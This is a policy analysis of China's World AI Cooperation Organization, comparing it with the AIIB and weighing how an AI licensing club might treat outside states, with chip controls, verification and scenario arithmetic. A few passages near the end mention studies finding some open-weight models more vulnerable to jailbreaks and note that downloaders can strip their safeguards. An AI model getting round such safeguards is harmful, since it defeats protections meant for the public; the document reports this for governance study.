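China's position is mixed. Its state broadcaster CGTN (2025) called existing initiatives "partial and often exclusionary", and its examples included the Bletchley Declaration, which China had signed at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain.

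American export controls determine who can obtain AI technology, whereas GPAI and the Council of Europe determine who takes part in writing principles. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and in 2026 it briefly required export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models, according to one contributor to CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from a Slovak institute. A country could belong to GPAI and still need an American licence for a model. WAICO can give a country a place in discussions about AI governance, but it can't issue that licence, so at most it can help the country use Chinese technology instead.

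### Measuring the gap that WAICO is meant to fill

In June 2026, a month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to locate the proposed body among its rivals. They coded fifteen AI governance instruments from public documents. For each one they scored how strongly it emphasised various themes, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combined five of the scores into an index:

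orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index can range from −2 to +3. Another score measures how open each instrument's membership is, from 0 for a club to 1 for universal membership. A "formalization" score gives an instrument one point for each of five features: a published charter, a budget, a secretariat, voting rules and a clear membership.

| Instrument | Entry | Orientation | Breadth | Formalization |
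|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as proposed) | Any state | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative | Any state | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| African Union strategy | Region | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Any state | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| ASEAN guide (Southeast Asia) | Region | 0.0 | 0.33 | 2 |
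| Seoul summit declaration | Club | −0.5 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Bletchley summit declaration | Club | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| GPAI | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| OECD principles | Capability | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Shared values | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | Shared values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
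| EU AI Act | Region | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

The bodies that select members by values all lean towards rights and safety. None of the eight Western-led instruments scores high on a separate scale measuring emphasis on closing the gap between rich and poor countries, and six score zero. Guey and colleagues conclude that no established global body combines universal membership with a focus on development and the absence of a values test. Only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative do, and the initiative is a declaration without an organisation behind it.

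The difference in emphasis looks real, but the empty space depends on where one draws the line. UNESCO's recommendation is also open to every state and has a positive score. If the coders had scored it half a point higher on development or half a point lower on rights, it would have matched the Chinese initiative. The index also has three positive themes and two negative ones, so a document that stressed all five fully would score +1, the same as UNESCO's. The UN's telecommunications agency, which works to close the digital divide and has universal membership, is not in the sample. Guey and colleagues reply that it is a technical agency and not a general AI body, which is a fair distinction but makes the gap narrower.

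They also acknowledge that nobody has tested whether different coders would give the same scores, and that fifteen cases are a small selection from more than a hundred institutions. They note that they had to judge WAICO by its founding statements, which tend to be broader than the negotiated legal texts they used for several of the other institutions.

WAICO's formalization score of 1 is out of date. The organization now has a charter, voting rules and a list of signatories, which would raise the score to at least 3. A working secretariat and a budget would raise it to 5.

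### Checking the three predictions

Guey and colleagues made three predictions before the membership was public. The first, which has held up well, was that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries largely absent from the Western-led bodies. Of the 37 members that SESEC lists, 16 are in Asia (where it counts Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. None belongs to the G7 or the European Union. The richest include two small oil producers, Brunei and Oman.

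They also expected the treaty to set no political or values-based condition for membership, and Magliveras's account confirms that it sets none. The Council could still reject an applicant for political reasons, but it has not yet had an opportunity to do so.

Their last prediction was that few countries would belong to both WAICO and GPAI. At least three of the 37 do: Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, which hosted GPAI's 2024 summit. The overlap is small, so the prediction holds, but it shows that a country can choose both. These three governments probably signed WAICO's treaty to add to their existing ties, not to protest against them.

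None of the predictions was very risky. Chinese officials had promised open membership a year earlier, and reports of which regions had been invited were already circulating when the paper appeared. The same results would also be expected if governments had signed mainly to please China, whatever they thought about the gap in AI governance.

India, the AIIB's second-largest shareholder and biggest borrower, is not on the list. Neither are Singapore, South Korea, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, all of which helped found the bank.

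### Point by point

| | AIIB | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Grievance | China had too few votes in institutions it belonged to | Developing countries have too little say over AI |
| What members receive | Loans, a say over lending | Training, access to partners, talks on standards |
| Money committed | $100 billion in capital, $20 billion of it paid in | No figure published |
| China's share of votes | 26.4% | 2.6% |
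| Rich democracies | Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Australia, South Korea and others | No G7 or EU state among the first 37 signatories |
| Rulebook to copy | ADB and World Bank charters and safeguards | Many principles and laws, but no obvious model |
| Outside approval needed | Bond investors, rating agencies, partner banks | Little so far |

China's grievance about AI governance differs from its grievance about the IMF. The IMF complaint could be measured in votes, and members had agreed on a remedy that the US Congress then held up. Before WAICO, there was no agreed remedy for AI governance and no single legislature to blame. China, itself one of the two leading AI powers, also makes the AI complaint mainly on behalf of others. A commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报), *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), argues that developing countries are badly under-represented and that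 governance is fragmented and lags behind the technology.

Guey and colleagues apply the term competitive regime creation to WAICO. Morse and Keohane use it to mean founding an institution to contest the rules of another. The term is an awkward fit because WAICO has not yet written any rules that could conflict with anyone else's. Guey and colleagues think WAICO is better described as "a caucus with an address", where developing countries agree on common positions and take them to the UN. WAICO's stated priorities, which include supporting the UN, are consistent with that description.

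The benefits of membership are also much vaguer. A government that joined the AIIB could apply for a loan. China has promised some 5,000 training places, but according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), it plans to provide them through centres linked to other groups, such as ASEAN, the African Union and BRICS. China's most attractive offer is its AI models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 just before the conference. The model costs much less to run than the leading American models, and it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and modify it, so a country doesn't have to join WAICO to use it.

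This could change. Chatham House cites reports that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download the companies' models. If China restricted downloads but exempted WAICO members, membership would become much more valuable and WAICO would look more like an AI club. The treaty, as Magliveras describes it, does not provide for such an exemption, and the restrictions would also make Chinese models less popular abroad.

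Because joining costs so little, a signature is weak evidence of commitment. Australia's cabinet argued for months before it committed money to the AIIB. A WAICO signatory has promised to pay dues, but the amount has not been set, and it owes nothing until it ratifies. The number of ratifications and the amount members pay when dues are owed will be better measures of support than the count of 38 founders.

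WAICO sells no bonds, so it needs rich members less than the AIIB did. Magliveras thinks WAICO's promoters are not much concerned with Western states, and that some of these states would not join anyway because they have their own rules, as the European Union does. Citing a private conversation with a Chinese official, Chatham House reports that China wants to expand the membership greatly, mostly by adding developing countries.

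WAICO also has less to copy than the AIIB's negotiators had. It has borrowed a way of charging dues from the Universal Postal Union, and it could adopt plenty of existing AI principles. But the EU AI Act is a law for one market and the G7 code is addressed to companies, so neither is a model for how an organisation of 38 states could set standards or check that its members follow them.

Finally, WAICO depends less on outsiders than the AIIB did. Because it is funded by dues and donations, it does not have to satisfy investors and partner banks, though it still needs members to ratify and perhaps companies to donate. Other countries' regulators and customers could put pressure on the Chinese companies that supply the models, but this would not affect WAICO directly.

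### The argument over whom it serves

China presents WAICO as a remedy for a real inequality. At the launch, Xi Jinping called it an answer to "the call of the Global South", a common term for developing countries, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). Guey and colleagues' scores for the Western-led bodies support part of this case, since those bodies have paid little attention to who gets access to AI. Their membership rules also exclude many of the countries with the least access. An organisation open to any state can reach governments that a democratic club would turn away, and some of the risks of AI will arise in those countries too.

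American policy also helps China's case. Veronika Blablová, a contributor to the CEIAS collection, thinks rapid changes in Washington, including the brief licensing of Anthropic's models, may make China look like the more predictable partner. A health ministry that builds its services on an American model has to consider whether it could lose access, but it can keep running an open-weight model it has already downloaded.

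Critics think WAICO's open membership will draw countries into a Chinese system. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, argues in the same collection that China promotes "cyber sovereignty", which in practice means deferring to state control of information. WAICO could spread that idea without replacing any existing body, by training officials, bringing governments together and helping set technical standards. Its members could then defend the Chinese approach in more influential forums. Caster is particularly concerned about Serbia, an EU candidate that signed on the first day. Chatham House makes the related point that China insists on keeping AI under human control, which within China means control by Communist Party bodies.

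The list of signatories gives this some weight, since many of them, including Belarus, Myanmar and Nicaragua, already restrict what their citizens can say and read. But those countries seem not to have needed China to teach them, and two democracies, Brazil and South Africa, also signed. Caster's case rests mainly on Chinese policy papers and speeches, because WAICO has not yet trained any officials or issued any standards. The case would be stronger if WAICO issued model laws or technical standards that make censorship easier and its members then adopted them.

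The technology may spread Chinese influence more effectively than the organisation does. Blablová describes WAICO as mostly a container for work that China already does with individual countries, and expects norms to spread through infrastructure and models more than through documents. A government that builds its public services on Chinese models will tend to hire people who know them, buy compatible equipment and prefer standards that suit both. WAICO's plan to match suppliers with customers could speed up this process, which began without it. By August 2026, no country had ratified the treaty, but users had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times.

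## Whether a rival to an AI club would adopt the club's safety rules

Nobody can yet observe whether a rival to an AI club would copy the club's safety rules, because WAICO has not yet written any and no group of states licenses the training of advanced AI models. The AIIB adopted much of the older banks' rulebook, despite American fears that it would not, but it did so under pressures that a rival in AI might not face.

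### What licensing clubs would offer and withhold

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) set out an early plan for such a club in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies, as meeting common standards of oversight. Members would ban imports of goods made with the help of AI from uncertified countries. A country could refuse certification and train whatever models it liked, but a carmaker that used one of those models to design its cars could be barred from selling them in member countries.

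Ho, Barnhart and colleagues paid more attention to rewards in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). They suggested that shared access to leading models might persuade states to accept common rules, but they also noted that a model useful for both medicine and weapons is hard to share widely.

More recent proposals rely on computer chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) borrows from the nuclear regime, in which one agency inspects countries' nuclear facilities and a treaty restricts exports to countries that fail to comply. An international AI agency would check how each country oversees its largest training runs. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would refuse to sell large numbers of the most advanced chips to any country that did not meet the agency's standards. They could reassess a country that later changed its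 rules.

The threat has some force because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country can't simply stockpile them. Belfield also describes chips that would need regular authorisation from another party and would slow down or stop without it. A club that sold such chips could cut off a buyer even after delivery.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations and require approval for any above 10^22. It would deny AI chips and chip-making equipment to states outside the treaty, which could also face sanctions, visa bans and eventually attempts to disrupt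 their AI projects.

The draft gives control to an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. The Council decides by consensus, so each country has a veto. It can add members, but the article that creates it sets no date or criteria for doing so. Most states would have to obey the rules and admit inspectors without having a vote.

### Four positions on outsiders

The first position is that a club should admit outsiders early, before they build something of their own. Scher and colleagues come close to this view, as they want almost every state in the agreement, starting with the strongest. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. But their aim is to prevent a dangerous training run, and they do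 not discuss rival institutions. The idea that early admission would prevent a rival is inferred from the AIIB, and the inference is fairly weak because China would probably have founded the bank even with more votes at the IMF.

Stix (2021) writes in *Foundations for the Future* that institutions are hard to change once they exist, which is another reason to decide on membership early. Stix adds that a larger membership needs more time to reach a common understanding before it can act.

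On the second view, a club can tolerate rivals because they will come to resemble it. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of other international regimes to weigh one central body against many. In a companion paper, Cihon and colleagues warned that a central body could be slow and brittle, and that demanding rules are hard to combine with wide participation. They also suggested that separate bodies might organise themselves, and that letting states choose between them could be beneficial. The prediction that a rival would copy a club's safety rules comes from the AIIB's example rather than from these arguments.

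Others fear that rivals will lower standards. Belfield warns of "compute havens", countries that would attract risky training runs through lax rules, much as tax havens attract money. Stricter countries would then lose business and might relax their own rules. American officials had the same worry about the AIIB, but there is only weak evidence that the World Bank eased its loan conditions in response to the new bank.

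The last position is to keep the club small because outsiders cannot catch up. Belfield also provides much of the argument for this position, which is that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, all in the United States or countries close to it, so a country that can't buy each new generation will fall behind. Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models together, and considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. But Belfield would also let excluded states earn access to chips, so the proposal doesn't go as far as claiming that a club can safely ignore outsiders.

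### Who would put pressure on a rival

The AIIB had reason to adopt existing standards because it needed cheap credit and rich members, hired experts from the older banks, and used those banks' checks on joint projects.

A chip supplier is the closest thing in AI to a creditor. AI companies have to keep buying chips, just as the AIIB has to keep selling bonds, so a supplier could require safety tests as a condition of sale. But a supplier has little leverage over a buyer it already refuses to sell to. Under the current American export controls, China would gain no chips by adopting American safety rules unless Washington offered to allow sales in return. Belfield recognises this and presents the Secure Chips Agreement as a way for an excluded country to regain access to chips.

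Financial investors are a poor substitute. In the CEIAS collection, Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says that Chinese companies make almost no visible profit from models that anyone can download. Investors might therefore push them to stop giving models away, which would also make misuse easier to control. But, like the AIIB's bondholders, these investors would be protecting their returns, and they might be as willing to profit from a dangerous model as from a safe one.

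Rich members probably did most to secure the AIIB's written safeguards, and WAICO has no G7 or EU members that could do the same. Rich countries could still pressure a rival's companies by restricting access to their own markets, as Trager and colleagues proposed. This might work for cloud services, where the customer knows who supplies the model. It would be much harder for cars or drugs, because customs officers would have to find out which AI systems were used to design them. An import ban would also put little pressure on a company that gives its model away.

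Shared expertise is the closest parallel. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that many leading AI figures from the United States and China signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk from AI to that of nuclear war. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that official documents from bodies as different as the UN, the G7 and NATO already describe AI in similar terms, as inevitable, world-changing, and both promising and risky.

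The lawyers and safeguards specialists who helped set up the AIIB brought procedures that other banks had used for decades, but AI researchers have no comparable procedure for showing that a model is safe. Scher and colleagues say that nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before it is trained. A rival could hire the same experts and run the same tests as the club, and both could still miss something.

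Joint projects tied the AIIB to the older banks' rules, but they look least promising in AI. To train a model together, a club and its rival would have to share their most valuable secrets, and Belfield considers the risk of espionage and theft very high. The international safety research project that Ho and colleagues propose is more realistic, but a rival could join it and still train its own models however it liked.

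### What Chinese companies have done so far

China isn't a member of any licensing club, so its companies' conduct gives some idea of how an outsider might behave. According to Chatham House, by August 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Vals Index of AI models, behind two versions of Anthropic's Claude.

Kimi K3 was much further behind at hacking. In July the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published a joint assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a known software flaw and measures how well it can develop a working attack. K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

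In October Moonshot removed data about hacking from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company said it aimed not to release open-weight models that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A week earlier, the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws.

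This is the best evidence for the second position, since a Chinese company accepted a safety limit that no club had imposed. The draft export controls may have influenced it, but they came from Beijing. However, Moonshot gave up little by making the promise while American models were so far ahead. The promise also weakens over time, because each time an American company releases a model that is better at hacking, Moonshot can release a better one too without extending the frontier.

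Ball (2025) warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, often with little computing power. Leaving out the hacking data probably works better than training the model to refuse requests, because a user would have to teach it the missing skill. A well-funded group could still teach it that skill.

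In the CEIAS collection, Veronika Blablová cites studies which found that some leading Chinese models are more vulnerable than comparable Western ones to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around safeguards. She thinks WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged more rigorous testing. Part of the difference may arise because Chinese companies release more of their best models with open weights, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* associates the weakness with open-weight models in general.

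### Where lending is a poor guide

If the AIIB finances a bad dam, most of the damage falls on people nearby. A dangerous AI model could harm people anywhere, so a single rival that doesn't adopt the rules matters much more. A delay in adopting them matters too. The AIIB set up its complaints system about two and a half years after its first loans. Finke puts China only about seven months behind the United States in AI, so an outsider that took as long as the AIIB could release several powerful models in the meantime. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, whereas a bank can stop paying for a dam when it discovers a problem.

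It is also harder to check whether an AI developer is keeping the rules. Journalists can visit a road and read the loan documents, but a training run takes place inside a data centre. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and colleagues assume that governments might spend billions of dollars on breaking an agreement in secret. They propose giving inspectors continuing physical access to chips, at least at first, and using methods such as interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to detect banned research.

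Some of this checking could move into the chips, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a treaty body's needs are very different from a national regulator's. A regulator can send police to a data centre that switches off its monitoring, but a foreign inspector usually can't. A rival could therefore publish the club's rules as its own and leave the club with no good way to tell whether it followed them.

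Military uses create another gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exemptions for defence and national security recur in AI laws, most clearly in the EU AI Act. The study left out military rules because governments often do not publish them. If a licensing club had the same exemption, a rival could copy its rules word for word and still train military models without outside scrutiny. Development banks had no comparable problem, because weak rules on resettling villagers offer little military advantage.

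Scarce chips make the largest models hard to build, which favours the fourth position. In terms of Lipscy's theory, training these models is closer to crisis lending, where newcomers struggle, than to development lending. When Belfield wrote the proposal in 2024, Chinese substitutes for Western chips seemed years or even decades away. But in July 2026 Huawei presented the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a large computing cluster designed to work without high-end American chips, according to PYMNTS's *29 Nations Join China-Led World AI Cooperation Organization*. One product launch doesn't show how many clusters Huawei can make or how well they perform, but a club could no longer assume that China has no alternative.

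Open-weight models make entry much easier for other countries, which can download, run and adapt them without training a large model themselves. These countries get many of the benefits of AI without needing a licence from a club. The AIIB gave borrowers an alternative to the World Bank, but they still had to apply for its loans and accept its rules.

### A five-state club and two outsiders

A made-up case shows how much the terms of admission could matter. Five states form a club and agree to license any training run of more than 10^26 operations. Each has one vote, and major decisions need three-quarters of the votes, or four of the five. Two other states, Maker and Buyer, want advanced AI. Maker produces its own chips and is about seven months behind the club. Buyer has money but has to import its chips.

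**Fixed membership.** Suppose the five decide that nobody else can ever join. Maker loses chip imports, but it can still train models and has a reason to start a rival organisation. It might adopt some safety rules to avoid accidents at home or reassure foreign customers. But it has no reason to admit the club's inspectors, because a good report would bring it no benefit.

Buyer can smuggle chips, rent computing power from Maker, or download Maker's models. If Buyer offers Maker land and electricity for data centres, it could become the kind of haven Belfield fears. The club would have given the two outsiders a reason to work together. Developing countries could now face something similar. An expert quoted in Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* warned that friction between WAICO and Pax Silica, a US-led bloc, could pressure them to choose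 a side.

Buyer could also wait. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, AI chips made by the American company Nvidia, cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can perform 10^22 operations in roughly a week. They also cite a historical trend in which better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If Buyer wants to finish a run in 13 weeks, then after t years:

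chips needed = 16 × (10^26 / 10^22) / (13 × 3^t)

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | about 12,300 | $385 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | about 1,400 | $43 million |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | about 150 | $5 million |

The true numbers would be higher, since chips rarely run at full speed and a data centre needs much more than chips. But the decline could also be faster, since Ball expects the cost of a given ability to fall by about 90% in roughly a year, partly because computing gets cheaper. Within a year, Buyer's run would also fall below the club's licensing threshold, so the club would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover models of the same ability.

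After four years the club's members would have much better models, and Buyer would still be behind commercially. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous when newer models exist. Keeping the club small therefore protects its members' economic lead better than it protects anyone's safety. It does give them time to prepare, as Ball suggests when he calls the most advanced models a preview of what many more people will soon have.

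**Full votes on a fixed date.** Suppose the club promises each outsider a full vote after three years if it passes an inspection every year. Maker would have to stop its unlicensed runs immediately and trust the members to keep their promise later. It would have reason to doubt them, since the US Congress held up China's promised IMF votes for five years. The club's offer would be more credible if the founding treaty gave the newcomer its vote automatically on the agreed date, with no further approval by any member's legislature.

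The club's voting rule affects how willing members would be to make such an offer:

| Members | Votes needed for three-quarters | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 (with Maker) | 5 | 2 |
| 7 (with Maker and Buyer) | 6 | 2 |

Maker could not block a decision alone, but it could with Buyer's help. If the club decided by consensus, like Scher and colleagues' Executive Council, every newcomer would gain a veto, and members would have a much stronger reason to delay admitting outsiders.

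Maker would probably protect itself by keeping its chip industry. It might also start a rival organisation while it waited, much as China built the AIIB without giving up its seat at the IMF. Stix expects participants with more resources to be able to join several regimes at once. Both sides would also want the right to withdraw. Finke recommends letting members of an AI treaty leave with four months' notice, so that they can respond if an outsider starts building a data centre large enough to compete with them. Maker could reasonably ask for the same right in case it never received its vote.

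Buyer would have less to give up and would probably accept, especially if it could import chips as soon as it passed the first inspection. Its vote would matter more later, if the club had sold it chips that need regular authorisation. If cutting off a member counted as a major decision, Buyer would need only one ally to prevent it.

**Access without votes.** The club could instead offer chips and models to any state that accepts its rules, but keep all decisions for the original five. It could limit the connections between the chips it sells to Buyer, an option Belfield describes, so that Buyer could run existing models but not link enough chips to train a very large one.

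Buyer might well accept. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets only five of its 191 parties keep nuclear weapons, and most countries have tolerated that. But Belfield expects large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent a similar division in AI. Buyer would also have little reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres if it could download a free Chinese model nearly as good as the club's.

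Maker would be a much less reliable member on these terms. It might accept the rules while it needed the club's chips, then leave once its own were good enough. Maker would have no votes in the club, whereas China had some at the IMF when it proposed the AIIB. The nuclear treaty is also a warning, since India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, North Korea left, and all four have nuclear weapons.

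Access without votes could therefore be enough to get Buyer to follow the safety rules, at least while chips are scarce and the club's models are clearly better than the free ones. Maker would probably need a credible promise of votes before it let inspectors in, and even then it might refuse if its leaders wanted AI mainly for military use. The club would have the most to offer Maker while Maker's chips were still poor, but that is when the club's members would see the least need to share their votes.
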